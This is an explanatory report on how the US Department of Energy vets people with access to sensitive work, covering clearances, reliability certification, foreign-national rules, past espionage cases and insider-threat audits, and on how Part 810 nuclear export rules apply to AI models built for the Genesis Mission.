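DOE sends a letter with its reasons to anyone whose clearance it proposes to refuse or revoke. Under 10 CFR Part 710, the person has 20 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge in DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, and can bring a lawyer and witnesses. The judge considers evidence of recovery, such as a scientist having stopped drinking since the letter arrived. The losing side can appeal to a panel within the department. Courts seldom intervene after that, because the Supreme Court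 held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the executive branch decides who deserves a clearance.

A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information but does not entitle them to any particular piece of it. The colleague who holds the information has to decide whether the person asking needs it for their work. Nobody reviews these decisions on a schedule, and someone who is refused can only complain to a manager. This need-to-know rule works well enough when one scientist asks another for a report. When a scientist asks an AI assistant, the permission check in the search software has to replace the colleague's judgment.

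### The Human Reliability Program

The *Human Reliability Program* (10 CFR Part 712) requires people who work on assembled weapons, or handle enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, to hold a certificate of reliability as well as a Q clearance. The certificate lapses unless the site renews it within 12 months. The programme covers judgment and health as well as loyalty, because a tired or drunk technician could do as much damage as a spy.

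Each renewal involves four reviews. The supervisor reports on the person's behaviour, including signs of unusual stress or recurring money trouble. A doctor and a psychologist assess fitness, with an interview every year and a written psychological test every third year. A manager considers those results alongside random drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist reviews the personnel file. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. Participants must report worrying behaviour in themselves and in certified colleagues. Some also have to pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* explains that the evaluation is no longer a general requirement and that each site now designates the posts that need it.

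A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take that person off the work immediately. The removal is a precaution and does not by itself reduce the person's pay. If the site manager then revokes the certificate, the worker has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. The hearing is harder to win than one about a clearance, because the worker has to show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify a return, and the judge may not consider any reform since the decision. Either side can then ask an Under Secretary for a final ruling. The online code showed an unspecified change to Part 712 in the two weeks before 10 July 2026, so anyone facing removal should check the current text.

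The rule could cover some AI staff, such as administrators who can copy the weights of a model trained on weapons data. They may never work near plutonium, but a site manager can nominate any post with "the potential to significantly impact national security". The manager must first consider whether other controls would make the nomination unnecessary. Requiring two administrators to approve every transfer of weights would probably be enough, and would intrude much less on their medical privacy. There is no public sign that NNSA has put AI administrators into the programme.

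### Foreign nationals and talent programmes

Foreign scientists do much of the unclassified research at DOE's open laboratories. DOE Order 142.3B, the Unclassified Foreign National Access Program, governs their access to sites, information and technology, including remote access. A host at the laboratory submits the visitor's identity, employer and CV, and describes the subjects, buildings and computer systems involved. Specialists in security, export control and counterintelligence comment, and an official at the site approves or refuses the request. The most sensitive cases, such as visitors from countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, go to DOE headquarters. An approval covers particular work over particular dates, so a student who moves from commercial castings to a reactor alloy needs another review.

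Congress set a stricter rule for the weapons sites in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Since 15 April 2025, DOE may not admit citizens or agents of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to the non-public areas of NNSA's laboratories and production plants. The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual if DOE has consulted other agencies about the risk and the Secretary certifies to Congress, 30 days ahead, that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified information. The ban does not cover the Office of Science laboratories, where much of the open Genesis work takes place, though some senators want to extend it to all 17 national laboratories.

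The act was written mainly for physical admission to a facility. It is less clear whether it also covers a Chinese citizen who opens a Los Alamos dataset from an apartment in Chicago, and a laboratory would be wise to get a written legal opinion before allowing such access. Order 142.3B would apply either way.

The rules on foreign talent programmes concern who pays a scientist rather than the scientist's nationality. These programmes recruit scientists to work for or with a foreign country, often through a second job or a research grant. China's Thousand Talents Plan is the best known. Since 2019 DOE has barred its staff and its contractors' employees from joining programmes run by countries it considers risky. DOE Order 486.1A now sets out this ban.

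The main document for outside researchers is the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the call for research teams numbered DE-FOA-0003612. It excludes anyone in a "malign" programme. Under Congress's definition, the scientist in such a programme receives pay, travel, a title or some other benefit in return for at least one of nine activities, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting others or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The sponsor must also be in a country of concern or on one of two government lists. Speaking at a conference or writing a reference for a foreign student doesn't normally count.

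### Wen Ho Lee and the missing tapes

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen, wrote simulation codes in the weapons design division at Los Alamos. In the mid-1990s American officials concluded that China had obtained details of the W88, a warhead carried on submarine missiles, and investigators came to suspect Lee. He had visited Beijing in the 1980s and had not reported that a Chinese weapons scientist asked him about the design. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, days after a newspaper described the investigation.

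Investigators did not search his office until then. They found that in 1993, 1994 and 1997 Lee had moved about 806 megabytes of weapons codes and data from the classified network to an unclassified one and copied them to portable tapes. He had a Q clearance and worked with these codes every day, so nothing in the vetting rules would have stopped him. Congressional investigators later reported that a Los Alamos program for spotting unusual network activity had flagged the early transfers, but that staff did not follow up. The FBI never found seven of the tapes. Lee said he had made them as backups and thrown them away.

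In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee on 59 counts, none of them for espionage. Some carried a possible life sentence. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, most of it in solitary confinement, while the case against him weakened. Many of the files in the case had carried a label for computer output that must be protected as Restricted Data until it is reviewed. Officials reviewed the files and classified them as secret only after the investigation began. Expert witnesses disagreed about how much of the material was already public, and an FBI agent admitted giving the court incorrect testimony about Lee's honesty. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of retaining national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologised for the way the government had held him.

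Lee copied a large part of the country's nuclear design software to places where it should never have been. But investigators started with a suspect and a theory about the W88, and pursued them for years without examining the computer records that held evidence of a different offence. An earlier, routine inquiry into why one user was moving so many files would have protected the codes better and treated Lee more fairly.

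In 1993, 806 megabytes was a strange amount of data to move, so the laboratory's alarm could rely on volume. On the Platform, it is a small dataset. A researcher preparing training data is supposed to gather thousands of files, clean them and copy them elsewhere, and an AI agent may do it for her overnight. Volume alone will therefore be weak evidence of intent. A more useful alarm would compare the files an account reads with the task its project has registered and flag, for example, an account working on cooling curves that is reading drawings.

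### Turab Lookman and the unchecked answer

Turab Lookman, a physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1999, used machine learning to search for new materials, the sort of work that the Genesis Mission now funds. He was a naturalized American citizen, born in India, and held a Q clearance. In May 2019, federal prosecutors charged him with lying three times about the Thousand Talents Plan, to counterintelligence officers at the laboratory and to an investigator reviewing his clearance.

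He pleaded guilty in January 2020 to one count of making a false statement. He admitted falsely telling a counterintelligence officer that he had neither been recruited by the programme nor applied to it. In September 2020 a judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a fine of $75,000. Prosecutors didn't charge him with passing on any secret, and nobody has shown publicly that he did.

The laboratory had asked the man about talent programmes more than once, but he had strong reason to lie. DOE did not ban its staff from such programmes until June 2019, a month after his indictment, so his crime was lying about his application, not applying. Honest scientists answer such questions truthfully, though careless ones may forget things. Someone determined to hide a contract will give false answers on the form, and DOE will learn of the contract only if it has a second source, such as a foreign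 university's website, a patent, a payment or a tip.

A signed denial is still useful later, because prosecutors can prove a false statement much more easily than they can prove that a scientist gave something away. The threat of prosecution may also persuade a hesitant person to disclose, but only if that person expects somebody to check. A laboratory that compared a random sample of disclosures with publication records every year would learn how often the forms are wrong, a figure DOE has not reported.

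### The insider threat programme and its audit

DOE set up its Insider Threat Program in 2014 under Order 470.5 to combine information held by separate offices. A security office may know that an engineer tried a locked door, while the personnel office knows she is about to be dismissed and the network team knows she has started working at midnight. Each fact is ordinary on its own, but an analyst who sees all three can consider whether they are related, and can refer the case to counterintelligence, the police or a manager, or offer the engineer help.

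DOE's insider threat programme performed poorly for years. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) compared it with the government's minimum standards and recommended practices, reviewed four earlier independent assessments, and interviewed DOE and NNSA officials and contractors. More than eight years after the programme began, DOE had not carried out seven required measures. For example, it did not ensure that employees were trained to recognise and report a possible insider threat. The earlier assessments had already produced nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but DOE had no formal way of tracking its responses.

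GAO traced the trouble partly to how DOE had divided the work. The official responsible for the programme sat in the security office, while the Office of Counterintelligence, which reported separately to the Secretary, controlled incident analysis and response. DOE had also not worked out what the programme needed, and its budget had no dedicated money for insider threat work at the contractor-run nuclear weapons sites. DOE accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations.

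In December 2024, DOE replaced the order with 470.5A. The new version puts a single Analysis and Referral Center inside the programme, under its senior official, and gives contractors detailed requirements. It also lists 14 responsibilities for the local working groups, where the old order had four vague ones. GAO (2025) counted the revision as progress on its priority recommendations for the department. By May 2026, GAO had closed five of the seven recommendations and rated the other two as partially addressed. DOE still had to finish a mechanism for tracking every reviewer's findings and to show that it had assessed the programme's needs and provided the resources.

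GAO based four of the five closures on the wording of the new order. For instance, it closed the recommendation to identify all the resources that support the programme because the order requires the senior official to ensure that the department's offices do so. This is a normal way to close an audit recommendation, but it doesn't show that a working group in New Mexico now has enough analysts. The two open items will provide better evidence on that.

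### Four hundred false alarms

Even a well-staffed programme can flag far more innocent people than threats, because real threats are so rare. Suppose that 40,000 people have access, that ten of them are threats, and that an alarm catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. The alarm would flag nine of the ten threats and about 400 of the other 39,990 people, so a flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 45 chance of being a threat.

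| Alarm | Threats flagged, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 400 | 1 in 45 |
| Stricter setting: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 5 | 40 | 1 in 9 |
| Two unrelated alarms like the first, both of which must go off | 8 | 4 | 2 in 3 |

The last row shows why DOE wants analysts to combine different kinds of evidence, but combining them helps less when the alarms are related, as real ones usually are. A scientist with a sick parent in Taipei may travel abroad, work odd hours and fall into debt all at once, and set off every alarm without having done anything wrong.

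Repeated runs make the problem worse. If the first alarm ran every month and its errors were random, an innocent person would have about an 11% chance of being flagged within a year. If each inquiry took ten hours, a single run would occupy two investigators for a year. Managers who can't spare the staff will start to dismiss alarms quickly, which may be roughly what happened at Los Alamos in the 1990s.

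After the Lee case, DOE extended polygraph testing, and a National Research Council committee examined the science behind it. The committee's 2003 report considered a hypothetical 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If it were set to fail only about 40 people in all, it would miss eight of the spies. DOE narrowed its polygraph programme in 2006. When spies are this rare, most alarms are false, so an alarm can justify a discreet look at the logs and very little else. Suspending someone's account or telling their employer needs a different kind of evidence.

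### Objections and the security reply

Civil-liberties groups and many scientists object first to who gets flagged. Lee's supporters argued that investigators had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese, and some officials involved in the case agreed. Critics made the same complaint about the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. In one of its best-known cases, prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for a DOE grant. They dropped the charges in January 2022, a year after his arrest, having learned that DOE's forms had not required him to disclose those affiliations.

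False alarms make unequal treatment worse. If 4,000 of the 40,000 people in the example had relatives in one country, and the alarm wrongly flagged 5% of them and 1% of everyone else, they would make up a tenth of the staff but receive more than a third of the false alarms.

Laboratories also lose people this way, including some who would pass every check, which works against the programme's aim of speeding up science. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States for a paper published in 2023. Roughly six in ten had thought about leaving the country, and many avoided applying for federal grants. DOE also competes for AI researchers with companies that pay several times as much and don't require a psychological interview.

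Security officials reply that the danger is real and that a single success can outweigh years of false alarms. Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos later took research posts in China between 1987 and 2021, some of them in fields with military uses. Changing jobs is legal, and the count shows that a foreign government thought the laboratory worth recruiting from, but not that any of the scientists took secrets. Officials add that the talent rules depend on contracts and conduct. In its call for Genesis teams, the Department of Energy promises not to enforce the rules in ways that target people by race, ethnicity or national origin.

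That defence works better for the talent rules than for the bar on four nationalities, which requires no evidence about the individual. The bar also would not have applied to Lee or Lookman, who were both American citizens with Q clearances. It may still be reasonable at the weapons laboratories, where a visitor can learn a good deal just from seeing who works with whom, and where Congress has allowed waivers. Extending it to the open laboratories would do far more harm, because many more foreign scientists work there and most of the results are meant to be published. The money would probably do more good if DOE spent it on checking disclosures and reading logs.

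### People DOE may never meet

A clearance holder at Los Alamos has a supervisor, colleagues who notice when she is upset, and guards who can search her bag. DOE has none of these safeguards for someone who signs in to the Platform from a foundry in Ohio. The executive order requires strict vetting of such users but, as LawAI pointed out, cites no regulation, so the working rules are in documents such as the funding call.

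The Department of Energy (DOE) reviews every application for undue foreign influence, separately from its scientific merit. Reviewers look at the CVs and declared funding of "covered individuals", who include principal investigators, project managers and anyone who does those jobs under another title. All of them must take research security training and certify that they are not in a malign talent programme. If an institution learns that a team member is in one, it has five business days to tell DOE. The department can require a person to leave the project, refuse the award, and share what it found with other agencies, and nobody can appeal its decisions.

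The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) confirms that a principal investigator need not be a U.S. citizen or permanent resident, and that a foreign institution can join a team but not lead it. The team must show in detail that the foreign partner offers something no American partner could. Amendments to the call up to late April 2026 did not change the wording of the required disclosure of foreign connections.

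The terms are looser for everyone below the project leaders. A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher counts as a covered individual only if she contributes substantively and DOE designates her as one, and the lead institution makes the first judgment. A team can also include partners who receive no DOE money. The call says only that people who need DOE's computers "may require individual vetting before being granted access". It doesn't specify which posts require vetting, what evidence would be used or how long the process would take. DOE may have settled these points in its agreements with teams. Those agreements matter more than the call because DOE warns that some of the call's administrative provisions may not apply to the flexible contracts it is using. A laboratory that joins a team works under its own contract with DOE instead.

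Time is the practical difficulty in vetting, because the first awards run for nine months, with a decision after six on whether the team can compete for a larger one. If vetting a new student takes three months, she misses half the period before that decision, and her supervisor will be tempted to let her work through a colleague's account. DOE's logs would then show the colleague's name while an unvetted student used the system. Quick, light checks for people who will see only publishable data would remove most of that temptation and free investigators to vet the smaller number who handle trade secrets or sensitive nuclear work.

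Suppose one of the students in the casting project is a Chinese citizen who works only with commercial records. She needs no clearance, but she can't visit the metallurgists she works with unless the laboratory obtains a waiver, because they are at a weapons site. Order 142.3B covers her access to the laboratory's unclassified systems, and export law may separately restrict sharing the finished model with her. The university has not listed her as a key member of the team, so DOE may never have read her CV.

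Suppose a researcher's AI agent copies 40 gigabytes to a university one Thursday night and sets off an alarm. DOE's analyst sees a foreign national, a large transfer and an odd hour. Her supervisor could explain that she is rerunning the whole analysis before the project's six-month review on Monday. But asking him about her by name would make him suspect her, and he writes her references. The analyst could first check whether the files belong to the registered task and whether the destination is on the project's approved list, both of which the Platform can record in advance. If they match, the analyst can close the alarm without telling anyone. If she has instead copied a foundry's confidential drawings to a private account, the analyst has a reason to call the supervisor that doesn't depend on her nationality.

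## Checking whether sharing a model is a nuclear export

The team could break the law by giving the finished model to the Chinese student on the casting project, even if she has an approved account and her supervisor trusts her. US nuclear export law covers knowledge as well as equipment, and it applies inside the United States too.

### The statute behind the rule

Section 57b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act bars Americans from helping, even indirectly, to make special nuclear material in other countries unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference*, a page for exporters, explains that the Secretary needs the State Department's agreement. The Secretary must also consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

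The ban covers ordinary nuclear power stations because a running reactor produces plutonium in its fuel. Under the law, an American who helps a foreign utility run its reactor better is therefore helping to produce special nuclear material.

Szuhsiung Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American, received a two-year prison sentence under this section in 2017. He had recruited American experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company, partly by checking reactor computer codes. Prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had stolen a secret. Morgan Lewis' *National Nuclear Security Agency Releases Part 810* (2018) reported that NNSA issued training after recent criminal cases because retired nuclear workers might not know that their duties continue after they retire. A retired reactor engineer who accepts pay to correct a foreign company's AI model could be giving the same kind of help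 as Ho's recruits.

DOE applies the statute through Part 810 of its regulations, which NNSA administers. The rule covers companies, universities, individuals and every government agency except DOE. Contractors run all but one of the national laboratories, and the rule doesn't exempt them, so a laboratory can't assume that DOE's ownership of the Platform allows it to share a model.

### Is the technology in scope?

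The activities Part 810 covers include converting and enriching uranium, making reactor fuel, developing and operating reactors, producing heavy water, and reprocessing used fuel to separate out its plutonium and uranium. This list comes from the copy posted by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade rules. Part 810 also covers technology for equipment made specially for these activities. It does not cover uranium mining, or fusion reactors apart from certain systems for separating hydrogen isotopes. One of the Department of Energy's October awards is for a digital twin (a continually updated computer model) of SPARC, a fusion machine. Part 810 largely does not apply to that project, but it would apply to a similar model of a fission reactor core.

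It is less obvious which equipment inside a power station is in scope. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* includes the steam generator of a pressurised-water reactor. It excludes the turbine of a boiling-water reactor, even though steam from the core drives it, because the turbine is outside the containment building. An engineer could train surrogate models of both machines with the same software and need an export check only for the steam generator model.

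Most of the foundry's commercial castings are outside the list too. If the foundry also casts pump casings that hold a reactor's coolant, the records for those casings are probably in scope. Someone has to separate those records from the rest before the team trains the model, because doing so afterwards is much harder.

For activities on the list, the rule controls "technology", which it defines as "assistance or technical data required for the development, production or use of" the relevant plants and equipment. "Assistance" means "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services" and anything else the Secretary decides to include. "Technical data" covers blueprints and manuals, along with calculation methods, algorithms and software that could have even an indirect effect on making special nuclear material.

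The 2015 definition fits a surrogate model well, though it was probably not written with neural networks in mind. If DOE controls a code that simulates a reactor core, a network that gives nearly the same answers a thousand times faster does the same job. DOE has also long treated software as an export. *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), the notice in which DOE added two countries to its approved list, says that small firms' requests often involve computer codes.

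It is harder to decide whether Part 810 covers a general language model trained on some controlled reactor manuals. Technology has to be "required" for the listed activity, and nobody needs a general chatbot to run a reactor. The Commerce Department's export rules define "required" narrowly, as the part of the technology responsible for the controlled performance, but Part 810 doesn't define it. DOE also has no minimum amount of controlled content below which the rule doesn't apply, as a LexBlog post about earlier DOE guidance noted, so a foreign reactor technology that Americans have modified slightly may become subject to the rule. Lawyers have argued about that since DOE dropped the word "Americanization" from its guidance without clearly changing its policy.

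The same reasoning could apply to a model trained on one controlled manual among a million harmless files. A cautious team would test whether it can get useful controlled information out of the weights, treat them as controlled if it can, and keep a record of the tests. DOE has not published its own test. Its public answers to exporters mostly date from before 2019 and don't mention AI models.

If a US company's AI agent designs a uranium conversion plant for a foreign customer, the company is giving that customer engineering advice, and it can't avoid the rule by arguing that no human wrote the advice. The company could also export something by accident. An agent asked to get prices for a reactor part might send the drawings to a supplier in India, and DOE would probably treat that as the company's transfer. Restricting the agent's contact with outsiders is therefore an export control as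 well as a cybersecurity measure.

### Is it public, or fundamental research?

Part 810 doesn't apply to information that anyone can get without restriction, technology that has been published or prepared for publication, the results of fundamental research, or the contents of some US patent applications. A Genesis team that publishes its model and training data from open university work usually won't need authorisation.

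According to DOE's frequently asked questions, a US company may give foreign customers a seminar based on documents in the NRC's public databases, but the company's own interpretation or analysis of those documents may be subject to Part 810 if it isn't public. This warning was written for human lecturers, but it also poses a problem for language models, which mostly produce new combinations of published material.

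If a foreign utility asks a chatbot trained only on public papers how to rearrange the fuel in its reactor, and the chatbot recommends a pattern, the answer could be read as public information in a new order. It could also be read as unpublished analysis for a particular reactor, which an American consultant couldn't give without checking Part 810. The second reading seems closer to DOE's wording, but it would make every general chatbot a possible exporter of nuclear assistance. No public case has turned up of DOE penalising an AI company on that basis, but no DOE statement rules it out.

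The exclusion for fundamental research depends on freedom to publish, not on who funds the work or whether a university does it. DOE gives the example of university research funded by a company that lets the university publish the results in papers and theses, which is exempt. The work would not be exempt if the company could first review the results and remove what it wanted to keep as a trade secret.

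That distinction matters for Genesis teams because many combine universities with companies. Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) has researchers examine what goes into a project as well as what comes out. It checks for military or intelligence funding, confidentiality agreements, unpublished inventions and limits on foreign participation. A professor who intends to publish everything may still have to stop because the foundry's records came with a confidentiality agreement.

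This exclusion may cover a paper but not the weights of the model it describes. A university may publish the paper and withhold the weights because a company wants exclusive use of them. The paper is a result of fundamental research, but the weights look more like the restricted, proprietary work that the definition contrasts with fundamental research, so it would be safer to treat them as outside the exclusion. A company also shouldn't rely on the phrase "prepared for publication" by announcing a plan to post controlled weights one day. The text doesn't define preparation, but DOE would be unlikely to accept such a plan for a uranium enrichment model.

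### Who receives it, and of what nationality?

Disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national is an export to that person's country, wherever the disclosure takes place. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Part 810 does not treat permanent US residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign nationals. Disclosing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen with a green card is therefore not a deemed export, but disclosing it to a Chinese citizen on a student visa is.

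DOE considers every citizenship and permanent residence a person holds. Someone who is both French and Iranian can't rely on the French passport, and DOE tells employers to ask for advice in such cases. DOE generally treats a Canadian who has formally renounced Indian citizenship as only Canadian. Commerce generally considers only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Iranian engineer who later became a Canadian citizen can be Canadian under Commerce's rules and still Iranian under DOE's.

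Merely employing a foreign national doesn't trigger the rule, but according to DOE's answers, it applies when the job gives the person physical or electronic access to reactor design or operating information. This matters for hosted models, whose weights never leave the laboratory in Tennessee. A user in Delhi who receives controlled information in a model's answers has received technical data, and so has a user in Chicago with an Indian passport. The company operating the model can't use the location of the weights as a defense.

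Whether a transfer has occurred is less clear if the user has an account but never asks a controlled question. DOE might treat the access itself as the transfer, as it does for files, or it might look at the answers the user received. The laboratory can avoid the question by blocking access until it has checked the user's citizenships. The Platform would need to collect these, because a university login usually confirms who someone is and where they work, but not all their citizenships. The approval process for foreign nationals to use laboratory systems collects much of that information, but approval to use a system is not an authorisation under Part 810.

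### General or specific authorisation?

If technology is in scope, not public and going to a foreign recipient, the exporter needs either a general or a specific authorisation. A general authorisation is already written into the rule, so the exporter doesn't apply for it, but has to meet its conditions and report afterwards. For a specific authorisation, the exporter has to apply, and the Secretary decides each application individually.

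The main general authorisation covers transfers to the countries and organisations listed in Appendix A of the rule. In June 2026, after adding Thailand, the Department of Energy (2026) put the total at 51. The Philippines and Singapore joined the appendix on 24 November 2025, the same day that President Trump signed the Genesis order. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026), exporters with pending applications to transfer ordinary reactor technology to Thailand could withdraw them.

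To get onto the list, a country needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Act. China, Russia and India have agreements but are not on the list, because DOE also considers other policy and security concerns. India's absence matters to American companies that want to sell reactor technology there.

The list is likely to grow. Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy* (2025) noted that President Trump ordered the State Department to pursue at least 20 new 123 agreements by January 2029. An export officer who loads the list into the Platform's access software should therefore update it whenever DOE changes the appendix. DOE's own published answers are out of date, because they still describe Mexico as authorised only for a few projects, although the 2025 list includes it without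 that limit.

eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, the government's online text, shows the other general authorisations in force in June 2026. One helps foreign employees of NRC-licensed plants who have passed the NRC's access checks, but it won't help most Genesis researchers, who work elsewhere. Another allows Americans to help foreign operators run existing civilian reactors more safely, even in countries outside the appendix, if international inspectors monitor the reactors and DOE approves in writing. DOE aims to answer within 45 days, and silence doesn't count as approval.

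The safety route is hard to use for models. DOE allows an American to teach staff at a foreign plant how to estimate the chance of an accident, but not how to redesign the plant. A human instructor can leave out design, but a language model trained on both safety and design records may answer design questions as readily as safety ones. The supplier would have to remove the design records or prove that users can't access them.

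#### Technology that always needs the Secretary's decision

Some technology needs specific authorisation even for close allies:

- uranium enrichment and other isotope separation that could apply to uranium or plutonium
- reprocessing of used fuel or targets
- fuel that contains plutonium
- large-scale heavy water production
- reactors, and certain accelerator-driven systems, meant mainly to produce plutonium or uranium-233

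The rule also has a narrower category, "sensitive nuclear technology", for unpublished information that is important to an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant. Its export must meet extra statutory conditions. DOE judges importance against what the receiving country already knows, so the same model might count as sensitive for a country with no reprocessing plant but not for France. The exporter would need specific authorisation for either country.

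An application must describe the technology, its value, the recipient and the project. To employ a foreign national who needs controlled access, the company must also submit that person's citizenships, work history and visa status, its plan for protecting the technology, and a signed promise not to use the technology for nuclear explosives or military purposes. DOE then weighs ten factors, including the country's record on nuclear treaties, whether it accepts international inspection, how much the technology would add to what it already has, and whether it could get similar help elsewhere.

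Neither kind of authorisation permits anyone to share classified information or protects an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that a recipient wants the technology for a nuclear explosive. A company that hosts a model and reads its users' prompts may be more likely to have reason to know this than a company that doesn't read them, but it would be foolish to stop reading them for that reason.

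### What to report, and what a mistake costs

A company using a general authorisation must report to DOE within 30 days of starting. It gives the recipient's name, address and citizenship, describes the activity, and confirms that the recipient has agreed not to pass the technology on without DOE's consent unless the general authorisation would cover the transfer. A company with a specific authorisation also reports when it finishes or abandons the work.

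Those duties are suited to a limited number of recipients. If a reactor model served 2,000 engineers in approved countries, the supplier would have to account for each of them, and it is unclear from the rule whether one report per institution would be enough. DOE now takes reports through its e810 web system, which could make bulk reporting practical if DOE agreed to it. The promise about passing technology on is also harder to enforce with downloaded weights than with a hosted model, because a recipient can copy the file in minutes without the supplier noticing.

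A deliberate violation can bring up to ten years in prison, or life if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Since a rule change in early 2023, the Department of Energy has also been able to impose civil penalties for mistakes that aren't crimes. It last listed the maximum as $127,973 per violation, and adjusts it for inflation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a team that left a controlled model open to one unauthorised user for a year could in theory face about $46.7 million.

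Actual penalties should be far lower, because DOE has to consider how serious the breach was, whether the company can pay and whether it reported itself. The company can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security can then confirm or reduce the penalty but not increase it.

DOE wants exporters to report possible violations within 30 days of finding them, with the dates, the technology and the name of everyone who received it. A team that hosts a model therefore needs logs of which users received which answers. Without them, it might have to report every foreign user as a possible recipient.

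### The neighbouring rules

A model that falls outside Part 810 may still need a licence from another agency. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Nexus* and Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Controls* both describe control of civilian nuclear exports as divided among DOE, the NRC and the Commerce Department. The State Department controls exports of military technology.

| Rules | Agency | Main subject | Example from a Genesis project |
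|---|---|---|---|
| Part 810 | DOE, through NNSA | Nuclear technology and assistance | A surrogate model of a reactor core |
| Part 110 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactors, fuel and specially made equipment | The coolant pump that a model helped to design |
| Export Administration Regulations | Commerce Department | Goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses | A model for machining strong alloys |
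| International Traffic in Arms Regulations | State Department | Weapons and related technical data | A model of a missile component |

The two nuclear rules differ mainly in that Part 110 covers physical items and Part 810 covers knowledge. DOE would therefore regulate sending model weights to Japan, and the NRC would regulate shipping the pump. The arms regulations have categories for nuclear weapons and naval reactors, but they do not apply where DOE or the NRC already controls the export. Mondaq's *Nuclear Export Controls* quotes the cross-reference that makes this exception. Commerce also leaves nuclear technology to DOE where DOE's rules cover it.

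More than one set of rules can apply to the same item. *Updated Export Control Disclaimer for 41 CFR 109 and DOE G580.1A* (Stern, Figueroa and Mayers, 2022), a notice on government property from NNSA's lawyers, lists the Atomic Energy Act, the arms and trade laws, the Espionage Act, Part 810 and Part 110 as possible controls. Approval under one doesn't remove the duty to check the others.

#### Commerce's attempt to control model weights

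In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models, the first US export control written specifically for weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

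Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, Commerce would presume approval for a group of close allies and refusal for everyone else. Published open weights were exempt, as were deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the allied countries.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The announcement did not itself change the regulations, so an export officer should check whether 4E091 is still in the current list. In June 2026 Commerce instead issued a direct order that barred foreign nationals from two named Anthropic models for a few weeks.

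The 2025 Commerce rule set a threshold for training computation that nearly every model Genesis teams train would have fallen below. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second does about 6 × 10^20 in a week, which might be enough to train a surrogate model of a plutonium separation process. The threshold was roughly 165,000 times higher. DOE can't use it because computing power is a fair guide to a language model's general ability, but not to the sensitivity of a small nuclear model.

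Commerce and DOE may also treat hosted software differently. Commerce has long advised that letting a foreign customer run software on a US computer isn't, by itself, an export of the software, although providing controlled information in the results can be an export. DOE has published no equivalent advice on AI models. Because Part 810 covers assistance as well as data, a hosted service could be easier to offer under Commerce's rules than under DOE's.

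### Two Genesis projects: SHINE and Prometheus

SHINE Technologies, a fusion and medical isotope company in Wisconsin, leads a nine-month Genesis project with Argonne National Laboratory to build an AI workflow that helps engineers design plants for recycling used nuclear fuel (SHINE Technologies, 2026). The workflow builds on two Argonne programs: AMUSE, which models the chemistry of separating used fuel, and ARTEMIS, which models how a whole plant fits together. The AI layer would compare many designs by performance, product quality and waste, and record how it made each trade-off.

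"Recycling" is the industry's word for reprocessing, which Part 810 covers. A tool that chooses good designs for a reprocessing plant is about as clear an example of controlled technology as AI could provide, whatever form its weights take. The exclusion for fundamental research probably won't apply, because SHINE wants to use the results in a commercial pilot plant. Individual papers from the project could still qualify for the exclusion if nobody restricts their publication.

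A label that SHINE puts on its data for one project may be wrong for the next, because the data's legal status depends on the activity. The company says its recycling process uses chemistry it has already proven at its medical isotope facility. Part 810 generally authorises extracting the medical isotope molybdenum-99 from irradiated uranium, if the process doesn't also recover the uranium. A foreign engineer might therefore see certain isotope records lawfully but need specific authorisation once SHINE uses the same records for fuel recycling.

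Prometheus, a larger Genesis project, applies AI across nuclear energy. Idaho National Laboratory leads it with other laboratories and companies. SHINE will contribute data from its recycling work and get early access to the tools. If the Prometheus team mixes that data into a general reactor assistant, a user might get reprocessing information from it. The whole assistant could then need specific authorisation for every foreign user, including those from Britain and Japan.

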